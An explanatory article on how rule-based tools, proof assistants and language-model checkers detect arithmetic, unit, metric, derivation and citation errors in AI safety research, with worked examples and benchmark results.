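# Automated checking of quantitative claims in AI safety research

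## What kinds of quantitative claim does safety research make, and what tools can check them?

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it relies on numbers, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test, how long a task it can finish alone, how soon AI could take over programming, or how much error a theorem allows. A quantitative claim is any statement that rests on a number, a formula, a derivation or a measured score. The errors in such claims are fairly ordinary, and a growing number of programs look for them. A checker is any tool that reads a text and reports possible errors. How much a checker can add depends partly on who has already reviewed the text, which varies greatly in safety research.

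### Who reviews safety writing

Some safety research appears as conference and journal papers, which referees read before publication. Much of the rest appears as preprints, reports from evaluation groups, company documents, forecasts and forum posts. According to a survey of these outlets by the Alignment Journal, a new venue for research on making AI systems act in line with human values, machine learning conferences rely on a restricted and rushed pool of reviewers, workshops filter poorly, and only the most popular preprints and forum posts tend to attract deep expert scrutiny. The journal's founders have an interest in criticizing existing venues, but people outside the journal describe much the same problems. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says the wait is about three months at even the fastest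 conferences, which he considers very long for work on current models. Many researchers therefore post first on a preprint server or on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and some never submit the work to a conference or journal.

Companies review their own system cards, the long reports they publish with new models to describe what the models can do and how they behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company ran every evaluation in-house except where the card names an outside tester, and that a separate internal team critiqued the findings on dangerous capabilities. The card also lists corrections. By early March, a month after release, Anthropic had changed one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and lowered others by a fraction of a point after a better search for cheating. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it withdrew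 a quotation that had come from a different model, and in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the model name on several figures. These errors are small and Anthropic deserves credit for listing them, but the lists can include only errors that somebody found.

Outside groups sometimes review company reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent March and April 2026 reviewing the section of an Anthropic risk report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. That argument relied on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the danger threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) counted this as a significant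 issue in its summary of the original review. Anthropic held a general right to veto publication of the review, which METR hopes to narrow in future. Such reviews are not routine. As thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report and did not. Evaluators also make mistakes, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one that the group had fixed in its best-known measure.

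Checking of forecasts and forum posts depends on volunteers. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, came with a simulation of when AI would outperform human programmers. Hundreds of people reportedly reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. A pseudonymous computational physicist, working unpaid in spare time, then read the simulation's roughly 300 lines of code. The resulting post, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), found that the write-up misrepresented parts of what the code did, which the invited reviewers had apparently let through.

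The Alignment Journal may narrow the gap a little. Its acceptance criteria start with correctness, including accurate computations and correct proofs, and it planned to move from invited papers to open submissions in October 2026. However, it doesn't accept benchmark papers, or capability evaluations that make no theoretical advance, so most of the numbers in system cards and evaluators' reports will need other referees.

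### Four kinds of error

A derivation error is a step in a proof or calculation that does not follow from what precedes it. For example, a hypothetical paper might show that a monitoring system misses each of two attacks at most 10% of the time and conclude that it misses both at most 1% of the time, though nothing in the paper establishes that the two misses are independent.

In a unit mismatch, an author combines or compares quantities that have different units or measure different things. For example, an author might add 3 GPU-days to 40 GPU-hours and report a total of 43 GPU-hours instead of 112.

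Metric misdefinition means computing a score by a different formula from the one stated, or presenting it under the name of another measure. Suppose a paper defines the attack success rate as harmful answers divided by all 500 prompts, but its table divides by the 400 prompts that the model did not refuse. A hundred harmful answers then come out as 25% instead of 20%. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* describes a suspected case of the wrong name, in a chart from the Mythos Preview system card. The caption reads "Dishonesty rate" and Mythos Preview scores highest, at 80%, but the chart's title and surroundings suggest a rate of honesty. The post's author noticed this while reading, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for problems in the card's plots, and the same chart was the first one it flagged. The author suspects a labelling slip but has not confirmed it.

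The last type is citation mismatch, where the cited source does not exist or does not contain the claim attributed to it. For example, a forum post cites a paper as finding a 30% fall in deception when the paper found a 30% fall in refusals.

Many of the fiercest arguments over numbers in AI safety are about assumptions, which fall under none of these types. One version of the *AI 2027* simulation assumes that the length of task AI can complete first doubles in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. According to titotal, the forecasters gave no good reason for the 10%. A checker cannot settle whether 10% is right, because the figure is a guess about the future and contradicts nothing else in the text.

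What follows from the guess is another matter. The doubling times form a geometric series, and their sum is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the curve reaches an infinite task length at that point whether it starts from 15 minutes or from a nanosecond. This follows from the assumption, and a program can verify it. The critique also contains an error that a program could have caught, and that two people missed when they checked the post before publication. titotal says the assumption makes the step from one-month to two-month tasks "60% easier" than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. About five doublings separate the two steps, and 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59, so the later step is about 60% as hard, or 40% easier. The argument still holds after the correction.

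Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *To Err Is Human* when they built a checker for published AI papers. They told it to report only errors with a clear right-or-wrong answer, such as faulty formulas and miscalculations, and to ignore experimental design, novelty and style. METR's review of the risk report found both kinds of problem. The miscounted answer is an error of fact. It is a question of judgement whether answers from 16 employees, whose lowest option was "<50% chance", can support a conclusion of very low risk, and this question mattered far more to METR's assessment.

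### Three families of tool

A rule-based tool takes input in a fixed form, such as table entries, a quantity with its unit or a list of references. It applies a set rule, for instance by recomputing a total, and lists the places where the input breaks it. It gives the same results on every run, but they are only as reliable as the rule and the extraction of the input from the page. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts. The developers inserted 68 fake citation commands and broken cross-references into papers, and the program found 67 with no false alarms. But when it looked up real references in databases, it often had only a title to search by, matched the wrong papers and raised many false alarms.

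A language model takes in the text and written instructions, and returns comments in prose. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such checker, OpenAIReview. It splits a paper into passages and has a model check each one against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so it can detect a symbol that conflicts with a definition several sections back. Each comment quotes a passage and explains the problem. Language models are attractive as checkers because they can in principle report any of the four error types, but the verdict rests only on the model's own judgement, so a person has to decide whether each comment is right. Nguyen and colleagues found that users of the public version of OpenAIReview complained most about false alarms and trivial points.

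A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its logical rules. The most relevant one here is Lean. Lean cannot read a paper, so a human or AI must first rewrite the claim as a formal statement, meaning a theorem in Lean's own language, and then supply a proof in that language. Researchers have done this for a theorem about "natural latents" from alignment theory. Lean either accepts the proof or stops at a step that fails. A small core program applies the rules, so acceptance does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. The core cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. If the meanings differ, the result is a misformalisation, which is a sound proof of the wrong claim. Proof assistants also check only for derivation errors, and cannot establish whether a cited paper exists.

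All three work only from the material they are given. The miscounted survey answer shows this limit, because METR learned of it only from correspondence with Anthropic. The published sentence was consistent with the published data, so no program could have found the error from the public report alone.

### Counting hits and misses

Recall and precision measure how well a checker performs. Suppose a text contains 10 errors and a checker makes 8 reports, of which 6 identify different real errors and 2 are false alarms. Recall is the share of the errors that the checker finds, here 6/10 or 0.6. Precision is the share of its reports that identify real errors, here 6/8 or 0.75. A checker that comments on everything can have high recall but low precision, so judging a checker requires both figures.

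Measuring precision is laborious but straightforward, because experts can judge whether each reported error is real. Recall is harder to measure because it requires the total number of errors in the text, which nobody knows for a real paper. Researchers therefore usually plant errors in a text they believe to be sound. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested language models and two commercial review tools on them, and the best system caught 71.

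That figure depends heavily on the choice of errors. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first batch, so he made harder ones, often by deleting information a careful reader would miss. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions of this kind. He also spread the errors evenly over his categories, and errors in real papers may not be spread evenly. For example, a checker that finds 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of omissions has a recall of 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 42% in a literature where omissions make up four errors in five. Litvak acknowledges that the test doesn't measure precision. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, which had unexamined faults of their own, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match an inserted error were correct.

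Testing a checker on errors that authors really made avoids the problem of artificial difficulty, but it can't show which errors the checker missed. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on published AI papers and had people review 316 of its reports, from 60 papers. The reviewers upheld 263, a precision of 83%. That figure should be treated with some caution because the reviewers were the study's own authors and all 60 papers had at least one report that the checker rated as potentially serious. To estimate recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The precision and recall figures therefore come from different errors in different texts, and using them together to describe the checker's performance assumes that the planted errors resemble the natural ones.

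Testing a checker on known natural errors gives imperfect estimates of both recall and precision. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) provides 91 such errors, annotated in 83 papers. Recall on this set covers only errors that people have already found, which are probably the easier ones. Measured precision can be too low, because any report outside the annotated list counts as false even if it is correct. The paper suggests, based on its case studies, that models would very rarely find a genuine error missing from the list. I find that hard to reconcile, at least for AI papers, with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who obtained nearly five error reports per published paper and confirmed most of those in the sample they reviewed.

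### What "reliably" has to mean

An author who runs a checker before posting a paper has the data and code and can usually dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two. The author mainly needs recall, especially on errors that would invalidate the main result. Precision matters because false alarms take time to read. The best system in Litvak's test cost 30 cents a paper and returned about 51 comments on each, and an author who finds that most of the first twenty are wrong will stop reading before the end. So for an author, a checker is reliable on a given error type if it finds nearly all the natural errors of that type and raises few enough false alarms that the author reads every report.

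A reader is less able than the author to judge whether a reported error is real, so the reader needs either a checker with high precision or a way to confirm the report without the author's help. Anyone can confirm a recomputed total by redoing the sum, but readers can't confirm a language model's objection to a proof in a field they don't know.

If a checker reports no errors, how much the reader can trust that result depends on the checker's recall for that type of error and kind of text, not on its precision. It also depends on whether the author already ran the same checker and fixed what it flagged. If so, the remaining errors are mainly ones the checker tends to miss, and it is almost certain to report none, even if its recall is high on papers that haven't been through it before.

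## Can rule-based tools catch wrong arithmetic, wrong units and impossible statistics?

*From e-waste to living space*, a 2024 study in *Chemosphere* of flame retardants in black plastic household items, estimated that someone who cooks with contaminated utensils takes in 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one of these chemicals, BDE-209. It compared this with the US reference dose of 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60 kg adult that is 420,000 ng a day, but the study gave 42,000 and concluded that the intake would approach the reference dose. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected the figure in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* and wrote that the intake was an order of magnitude below the reference dose. By then many people were considering replacing their kitchenware with wood or metal, according to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic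 Spatulas Concern Scientists*.

A calculator check could have revealed this error, but not the other one in the same estimate. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained in a second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* that they had misread the exposure formula, which came from an earlier study of cooking. The correct calculation was 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, or about 7,900 ng a day. A program can confirm that product, but only someone who understood the earlier study could see that the original calculation multiplied the wrong quantities. The first correction lowered the estimated intake from 83% of the reference dose to 8%, and the second lowered it to about 2%.

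The Black Spatula Project, an open initiative named after the affair, tests how well language models find errors in scientific papers. heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says the project had checked around 500 papers early on, with a false alarm rate of about 10% and a cost between 15 cents and several dollars a paper. The founder, Steve Newman, said the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to confirm the errors. A language model could be useful even for the single multiplication in the black spatula case, because the three numbers were in running prose and had to be recognised as related before a calculator could check them.

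### Units as lists of exponents

Dimensional analysis checks whether a formula makes physical sense without calculating its value. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) defines a dimension as a rule that gives each base dimension an exponent. If the base dimensions are length, time and mass, velocity is (1, −1, 0), acceleration is (1, −2, 0) and mass is (0, 0, 1).

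A program works through a formula from the innermost brackets outwards. For a product, it adds the two lists of exponents, so mass times acceleration gives (1, −2, 1), the dimension of force. For a quotient, it subtracts them, and for a power, it multiplies the list by the power. The lists on both sides of a sum, difference, comparison or equals sign must be equal, or the program reports an error. The input to a logarithm or exponential must be a pure number, whose exponents are all zero.

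These rules would not have caught the error in the utensils study, because multiplying kilograms by nanograms per kilogram per day gives nanograms per day whether the result is 42,000 or 420,000.

They also miss errors between units of the same dimension. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because ground software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds when the interface specified newton-seconds. Both units are force multiplied by time, so their dimensions match. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) gives each unit its own exponent, so adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer converts one into the other. The system also checks that conversion factors are consistent. If a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 metres, a yard must be 0.9144 metres, so a mistyped declaration of 0.9 metres produces a contradiction. The same check would catch a paper that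 converts 1,000 hours on one type of chip into 400 hours on another in one table and 300 in the next.

Research on checking units in programming languages goes back to the 1970s, and Bobbin and colleagues list work in Fortran, Ada, C++ and Haskell. F# has built-in units, but Allen points out that the programmer types each conversion factor by hand and nothing links the number 3.28084 to feet and metres. *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (Botta and Jansson, 2026) builds dimensional analysis into Idris. In *physical units* (Walck, Tooby-Smith and Tao, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Terence Tao shared an implementation of the standard scientific units that he had written for fun.

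Bobbin and colleagues proved in Lean that their rules for combining dimensions are correct, then used the rules to check a formula for the energy between two molecules. Users of their system can also add base dimensions, such as currency, so a safety researcher could add floating-point operations or tokens.

Unit errors are common enough in scientific software to make automated unit checking worthwhile. Allen cites a survey in which a simple detector found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Allen also cites a weather model whose code converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. Unlike source code, though, a paper's text usually doesn't state every operation explicitly.

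### How much compute did the training run use?

Forecasters and regulators often measure a training run by its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 2,500 H100 chips, made by Nvidia. Each chip can perform 989 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the developer achieves 40% of that in practice. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

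2,500 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With operations and time as base dimensions, the chip's rate has exponents (1, −1) and the duration has exponents (0, 1). The number of chips and the 40% are pure numbers. The exponents add up to (1, 0), which is correct for a count of operations.

Suppose the author forgets the duration and reports 9.9 × 10¹⁷. This is a rate, with exponents (1, −1), so a program rejects any comparison with a total. The two are easy to confuse because people write "FLOPS" for both. If the author multiplies by 90 but forgets to convert days into seconds, the result is too small by a factor of 86,400. The dimensions are still right, so only a checker that treats days and seconds as different units will catch the error.

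The most consequential mistake in this example passes both checks. An H100 performs 1,979 teraFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its 16-bit rate. An author who uses the 8-bit rate for a 16-bit run gets 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the exponents are still (1, 0). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this mistake would put the model over a legal threshold. The author could declare 8-bit and 16-bit operations as separate units, and the program would then reject calculations that mix them. This only helps if the number keeps its label, and someone who copies the wrong line of a data sheet may well copy the wrong label or none.

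Checks that compare only base dimensions can also miss unit errors in dimensionless quantities. Researchers measure a language model's prediction error in nats if they use natural logarithms, or in bits if they use base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats. A model that scores 2.5 bits per token looks worse than one that scores 2.0 nats per token, but it is better, because 2.5 bits is only about 1.73 nats. Both units have exponents of zero in the usual base dimensions, so the comparison passes. A checker can treat them as two units with a fixed conversion factor, but the author has to state which one each score uses.

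Percentages and percentage points are also both pure numbers, so dimensional analysis can't distinguish them. If a model's deception rate drops from 20% to 15%, it has fallen by 5 percentage points, or by 25%. A program that has both rates and the phrase "fell by 5%" can recompute the change and report that the relative fall was 25%.

Strict unit rules can also wrongly flag correct work. Papers on scaling often plot a model's error against the logarithm of its training compute, but Allen's rules forbid taking the logarithm of a quantity in FLOP. The author would have to divide the compute by one FLOP first, which doesn't change the plot. An author who gets a warning about this for every figure will probably turn the checker off.

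### Recomputed p-values and impossible means

Psychologists report many of their results in a fixed format, which makes large-scale checking much easier. A typical result consists of a test statistic, sometimes with its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on sample size), and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The other numbers determine the p-value, so it can be recomputed. The program statcheck does this for each result it finds in the standard format in an article, and reports any printed p-value that differs from the recomputed one by more than rounding can explain.

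Suppose a paper reports z = 1.80, p = .036. For a two-sided test, which counts extreme results in both directions, z = 1.80 gives p = .072. The printed z may have been rounded from any value between 1.795 and 1.805, but p would still be between about .071 and .073. Statcheck therefore reports an inconsistency, and classifies it as serious because the printed p is below the usual threshold of .05 and the recomputed p is above it.

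*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known application, in which Statcheck's developers ran the program on about a quarter of a million p-values. Around half of the papers had at least one p-value that did not match the recomputed value. That figure includes any false alarms, and it counts wrong last digits as well as reversed conclusions.

The example shows how a false alarm can arise. Half of .072 is .036, so the author may have correctly reported a one-sided test, which counts extreme results in one direction only. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a related program that recomputes p-values from tables. It has a setting for one-sided tests, but the user still has to check the direction by hand. Corrections for multiple tests also cause false alarms. An author who runs three tests may multiply each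 p-value by three to guard against a chance finding, and the printed value then no longer matches the test statistic.

The psychologist Thomas Schmidt argued in 2016 that statcheck penalises papers that apply a necessary correction and passes papers that leave it out. The developers, led by Michèle Nuijten, tested the program against hand-checked results and reported an overall accuracy of at least 96%. A checker with high accuracy can still raise many false alarms, because most p-values are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 p-values are wrong, and a checker finds 85 of them but also flags 4% of the 900 correct ones. It classifies 95% of all the values correctly, but 36 of the 121 values it flags are false alarms, so its precision is 70%.

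The GRIM test needs even less information. Nick Brown and James Heathers designed it for means of whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 7. The sum of such ratings is a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the number of people. Suppose a paper reports that 16 people gave an average rating of 3.41. Their ratings would have to add up to about 54.56, but the nearest possible sums, 54 and 55, give means of 3.38 and 3.44, so no set of 16 ratings can average 3.41.

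Allard's post on GRIMMER, which extends the check from means to standard deviations, reports that Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. The stated number of participants may be wrong, so an impossible mean doesn't prove misconduct or even a miscalculation. For example, 16 whole-number ratings can't average 3.41. If one person skipped the question, that mean is still impossible, because 15 ratings average 3.40 with a sum of 51 and 3.47 with a sum of 52. But 17 ratings with a sum of 58 average 3.41 to two decimal places.

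GRIM is useful for safety evaluations because many of them report success rates on small sets of tasks. If a paper reports that an attack succeeded on 34% of 40 prompts, something is wrong, since 13 successes would be 32.5% and 14 would be 35%. Perhaps the authors dropped two prompts and divided 13 by 38. GRIM catches fewer errors as samples grow, and with 100 or more ratings, every mean reported to two decimal places is possible. It also fails if graders award partial credit, and it needs adjusting if the authors average over repeated runs, because five runs on 40 prompts allow steps of half a percentage point. Similar consistency tests exist for classifier scores.

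When papers report results in a fixed format, one person can check thousands of them. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that the chemist Mathias Christmann used a Python script to check mass measurements in more than 3,000 papers from the journal *Organic Letters*, and that only 40% of the papers were free of errors. He wrote the script with the help of language models, and the university says this required no programming experience. Safety researchers could presumably write such scripts just as easily, but they have no equally uniform way of reporting results.

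*Reading the Data Back* (2026) notes that all these statistical screens check only the summaries printed in a paper. If a researcher averages the wrong spreadsheet column and copies the result correctly, the mean may still pass GRIM.

### Testing a formula with algebra or random numbers

A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or SymPy, handles formulas as symbols. To check whether two expressions are equal, it subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For polynomials this always works, because the program can multiply out the brackets and compare coefficients. With logarithms, exponentials or absolute values, the program may fail to simplify the difference to zero even when the expressions are equal.

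Putting random numbers into both sides of an equation is often a quicker way to check it. Suppose a paper gives 2p as the probability that at least one of two independent attacks succeeds, where each succeeds with probability p. The correct expression is 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.3, the paper's formula gives 0.6 and the correct one gives 0.51. One disagreement too large to be a rounding error is enough to show that a formula is wrong.

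Agreement is weaker evidence, but for polynomials the chance of a false match has a known limit. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, and a program picks each variable's value at random from S numbers, the two agree with probability at most d/S. With degree 4 and a million possible values, a wrong identity passes one exact test with probability at most 4 in a million. Inequalities have no such guarantee, because an inequality can hold almost everywhere and fail only in a small region that the random values miss.

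The mathematician John D. Cook had numerically checked a formula that converts quaternions, lists of four numbers that can describe a rotation, into matrices. His Python code was right, but the formula on the page had one wrong subscript, which a reader emailed him about roughly a year later. *Quaternion Rotations, Claude, and Lean* (Cook, 2026) describes how he asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to prove the printed formula in Lean. Claude found that one entry had q₁q₃ on the page but q₂q₃ in the code. It used the code's version, and Lean accepted the proof after four rounds of corrections.

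The printed formula would have failed a numerical check at most values. In a rotation matrix, the squares of the entries in each row sum to 1. For the quaternion (0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), the affected row should be (0.64, 0.6, 0.48), but the printed formula gives (0.64, 0.6, 0), whose squares sum to 0.77. Both versions would have passed at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a natural choice for a quick test, because q₁ and q₂ are equal there. Random values are therefore a better test than tidy ones.

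Cook's original check failed for the simpler reason that it ran on the code and not on the printed formula. Cook now often generates one from the other, so only one has to be written correctly.

### Getting the numbers out of the text

All of these tools need somebody to identify the quantities in a text, their units and what they refer to. Extracting the text can itself introduce errors. The Black Spatula Project recommends working from a paper's LaTeX source where possible, because conversion from PDF may garble the formulas.

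Language models are the obvious choice for this work, and developers often add a second model to check the first. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that collects statistics from papers to combine their results. A second model has to find each extracted number in the paper's results section, tables or figure captions, either exactly or within rounding. Its instructions exclude numbers from passages about other studies. This guards against invented numbers, but it can miss a number that appears in the paper and belongs to a different experiment.

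AI agents often seem to mix up numbers when they write papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 agent-written papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether the value appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

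The team then built a rule-based checker that also compares the words around a number with the labels of the possible sources. It certified 85 claims, or 23% of those it evaluated, and human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 (92%). In two samples of the claims it left uncertified, annotators traced 57% and 72% to a proper source, so when the checker doesn't certify a claim, that mostly means a person should look at it. A language model with the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

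*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) avoids much of the guesswork by requiring the writer to supply the calculation behind each number. Whenever an AI agent types a number into a paper, it must also write a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw data. A program reruns the code and checks that the result rounds to the printed value. The code may not contain the printed value or read data that the agent has changed during the session. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors across 24 papers and had agents revise the papers. When the check ran automatically at each edit, no planted error survived. When their main writing agent could choose whether to run the check, as many errors remained as with no check.

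The method needs the raw data, so it suits authors much better than readers who have only a PDF. It also doesn't establish that the code calculates what the sentence means, as Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge. In their example, the code counts 14 data series where the sentence refers to 12 distinct ones, and the check passes. They therefore require the agent to describe in words what each calculation does, so that a co-author or a second model can compare the description with the sentence.

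## Can a language model find a faulty derivation by reading the paper?

The tools in the last section need numbers and formulas in a fixed form, but much of a derivation is prose. An author may define a symbol on page 2, prove a lemma about it on page 5 and apply the lemma in an appendix, perhaps to a case it doesn't cover. A language model can read all of these passages as ordinary text, so researchers have tried asking models to list the mistakes in a paper.

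### How the checkers work

In the simplest set-up, a program sends the model a whole paper and tells it to report every error. The model returns a list that gives the location of each reported error, such as an equation number or a quoted sentence, and explains the problem. The locations save the reader time and allow a program to score the list automatically by comparing it with a list of known errors.

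Many systems make several passes over a paper. OpenAIReview, for example, reads passage by passage, then calls the model to merge comments on the same point. Nguyen and colleagues say the main advantage over a single pass is that the model makes more comments.

Other passes are meant to remove false alarms. In Bianchi and colleagues' checker, GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, and a second GPT-5 call re-examines each one, drops those that look unfounded and marks those that could change a result. A further call proposes corrections, and the whole process costs less than 50 cents a paper. The first two calls use the same model, though, so the second may accept a false alarm for the same reason the first raised it.

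A third design uses other programs for part of the work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a system in which language models pick out the claims to check. A computer algebra system then tests the equations, Python code recomputes the numbers, and a separate component fetches the cited papers and compares them with the text.

### Poor scores on hard tests

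Language models did badly on an early test with natural errors in May 2025. The test used SPOT, the set of 91 errors from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. The researchers collected candidate errors from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and kept only those that the original authors had acknowledged. They gave ten models the text and images of each paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, with a recall of 10.1%.

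At a precision of 6.1%, a user has to read about 16 reports to find one that matches a known error. The real ratio was probably somewhat better, since some unmatched reports may have been correct. Recall also varied greatly by type of error. Of the 91 errors, 27 were reused or manipulated images and 37 were in equations and proofs. Within four runs, o3 found none of the image errors and 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4% of those, and the other four models in that comparison found less than 5%. So one model could already find many faulty derivations in early 2025, if the user ran it several times and read the results.

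Repeated runs have limits, however. By the count that the researchers used for repeated runs, o3 found 18.4% of all the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of discovery in each run, four runs would find

1 − (1 − 0.184)⁴ ≈ 56%.

The actual figure is much lower because the errors differed in difficulty. The model found some often and others almost never, and extra runs do little to help a model find the hard ones.

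Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) deliberately made their *FLAWS* benchmark hard. They took papers from a 2025 machine learning conference and had a model list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model searched the altered paper, and the researchers threw out any error it found. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which only 632 (7%) passed all the filters. The final benchmark has 713 errors written by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, one in each altered paper.

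Five models then had to quote up to ten suspicious passages per paper, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best. Its first choice contained the planted error in 9.0% of papers, and its full list contained it in 39.1%. It quoted about 8.5 passages per paper, so a user would have to read roughly 22 passages for each planted error found.

The 39.1% is a poor guide to performance on ordinary errors because the filters had removed most of the easy ones. But the scoring was generous, since a model received credit for quoting the right passage even if it misunderstood the error. An author who sees a faulty sentence flagged with a wrong explanation may well dismiss the flag.

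### Thousands of published papers

By December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues had run their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The average number per paper rose in all three venues:

| Venue | First period | Mistakes reported per paper | Last period | Mistakes reported per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
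| NeurIPS | 2021 | 3.8 | 2025 | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 2018 | 4.1 | 2025 | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 2022–23 | 5.0 | 2025 | 5.5 |

These are the checker's reports, most of them unconfirmed. Papers have also grown longer, which gives a checker more text to flag, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers. The number of reports still rose. An increase in mathematics per page could produce the same trend, so the rise doesn't establish that authors have become more careless.

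Of the reports, 54% concerned mathematics or formulas. One was about a 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs. The paper includes a theorem that its network never gives two different graphs the same output, provided that the network's component functions never give different inputs the same output. The network starts with a number for each node, computes an updated number for each, and pools the old and new numbers into one unordered collection. The proof assumes that two equal collections must come from the same nodes with the same numbers. The checker reported that the collection doesn't record which number belongs to which node.

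A human reviewer then showed that the theorem itself is false. Suppose the update swaps 0 with 1, and 2 with 3. A graph with two unconnected nodes numbered 0 and 2 gets the updated numbers 1 and 3, and a graph with nodes numbered 1 and 3 gets 0 and 2. In both cases the collection contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the network gives the same output for two different graphs. This counterexample takes about a minute to check. The checker's objection established less, since a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a bad step.

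In a different paper, the checker found an invalid step in a probability argument, and the human reviewer concluded that this error invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Most confirmed mistakes were smaller. The reviewers rated 86 of the 263 as potentially substantive. The checker rated 76 that way, including 62 of the reviewers' 86. A user who read only the reports that the checker considered potentially substantive would therefore have missed 24 of the 86.

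The false alarms often had mundane causes. In one case, PDF-to-text software dropped a square root sign, which turned a correct error rate of 1/√n into 1/n, and the checker reported the rate as wrong. In another, a paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker gave Z the meaning it usually has in other papers. Safety papers may be prone to this kind of false alarm because authors in a young field often invent their own notation.

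The checker proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the reviewers accepted 157 of those corrections. The abstract reports correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but that figure is 157/207, the share of proposed fixes that were correct. The share of mistakes with a correct fix is 157/240, or 65%. This metric misdefinition is easy to miss because the body of the paper states all three counts correctly.

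### Planted errors and newer models

In mid-2026, Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including machine learning, genomics and econometrics. They tested the strongest models on 24 papers. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% when run inside OpenAIReview.

The smallest edits were the hardest to find. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the local changes to mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index. A single prompt found 46% of these changes, so reading by passages barely helped. The researchers inspected 40 planted errors by hand and judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims. They ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which probably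 made it worse at working through calculations.

The category closest to a derivation error is faulty reasoning, such as a circular argument or a missing case in a proof. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 70% of these errors, but that figure seems to rest on very few examples. The four systems compared scored 10%, 40%, 60% and 70%, which would fit a test with only ten such errors, where each detection would change the score by ten points.

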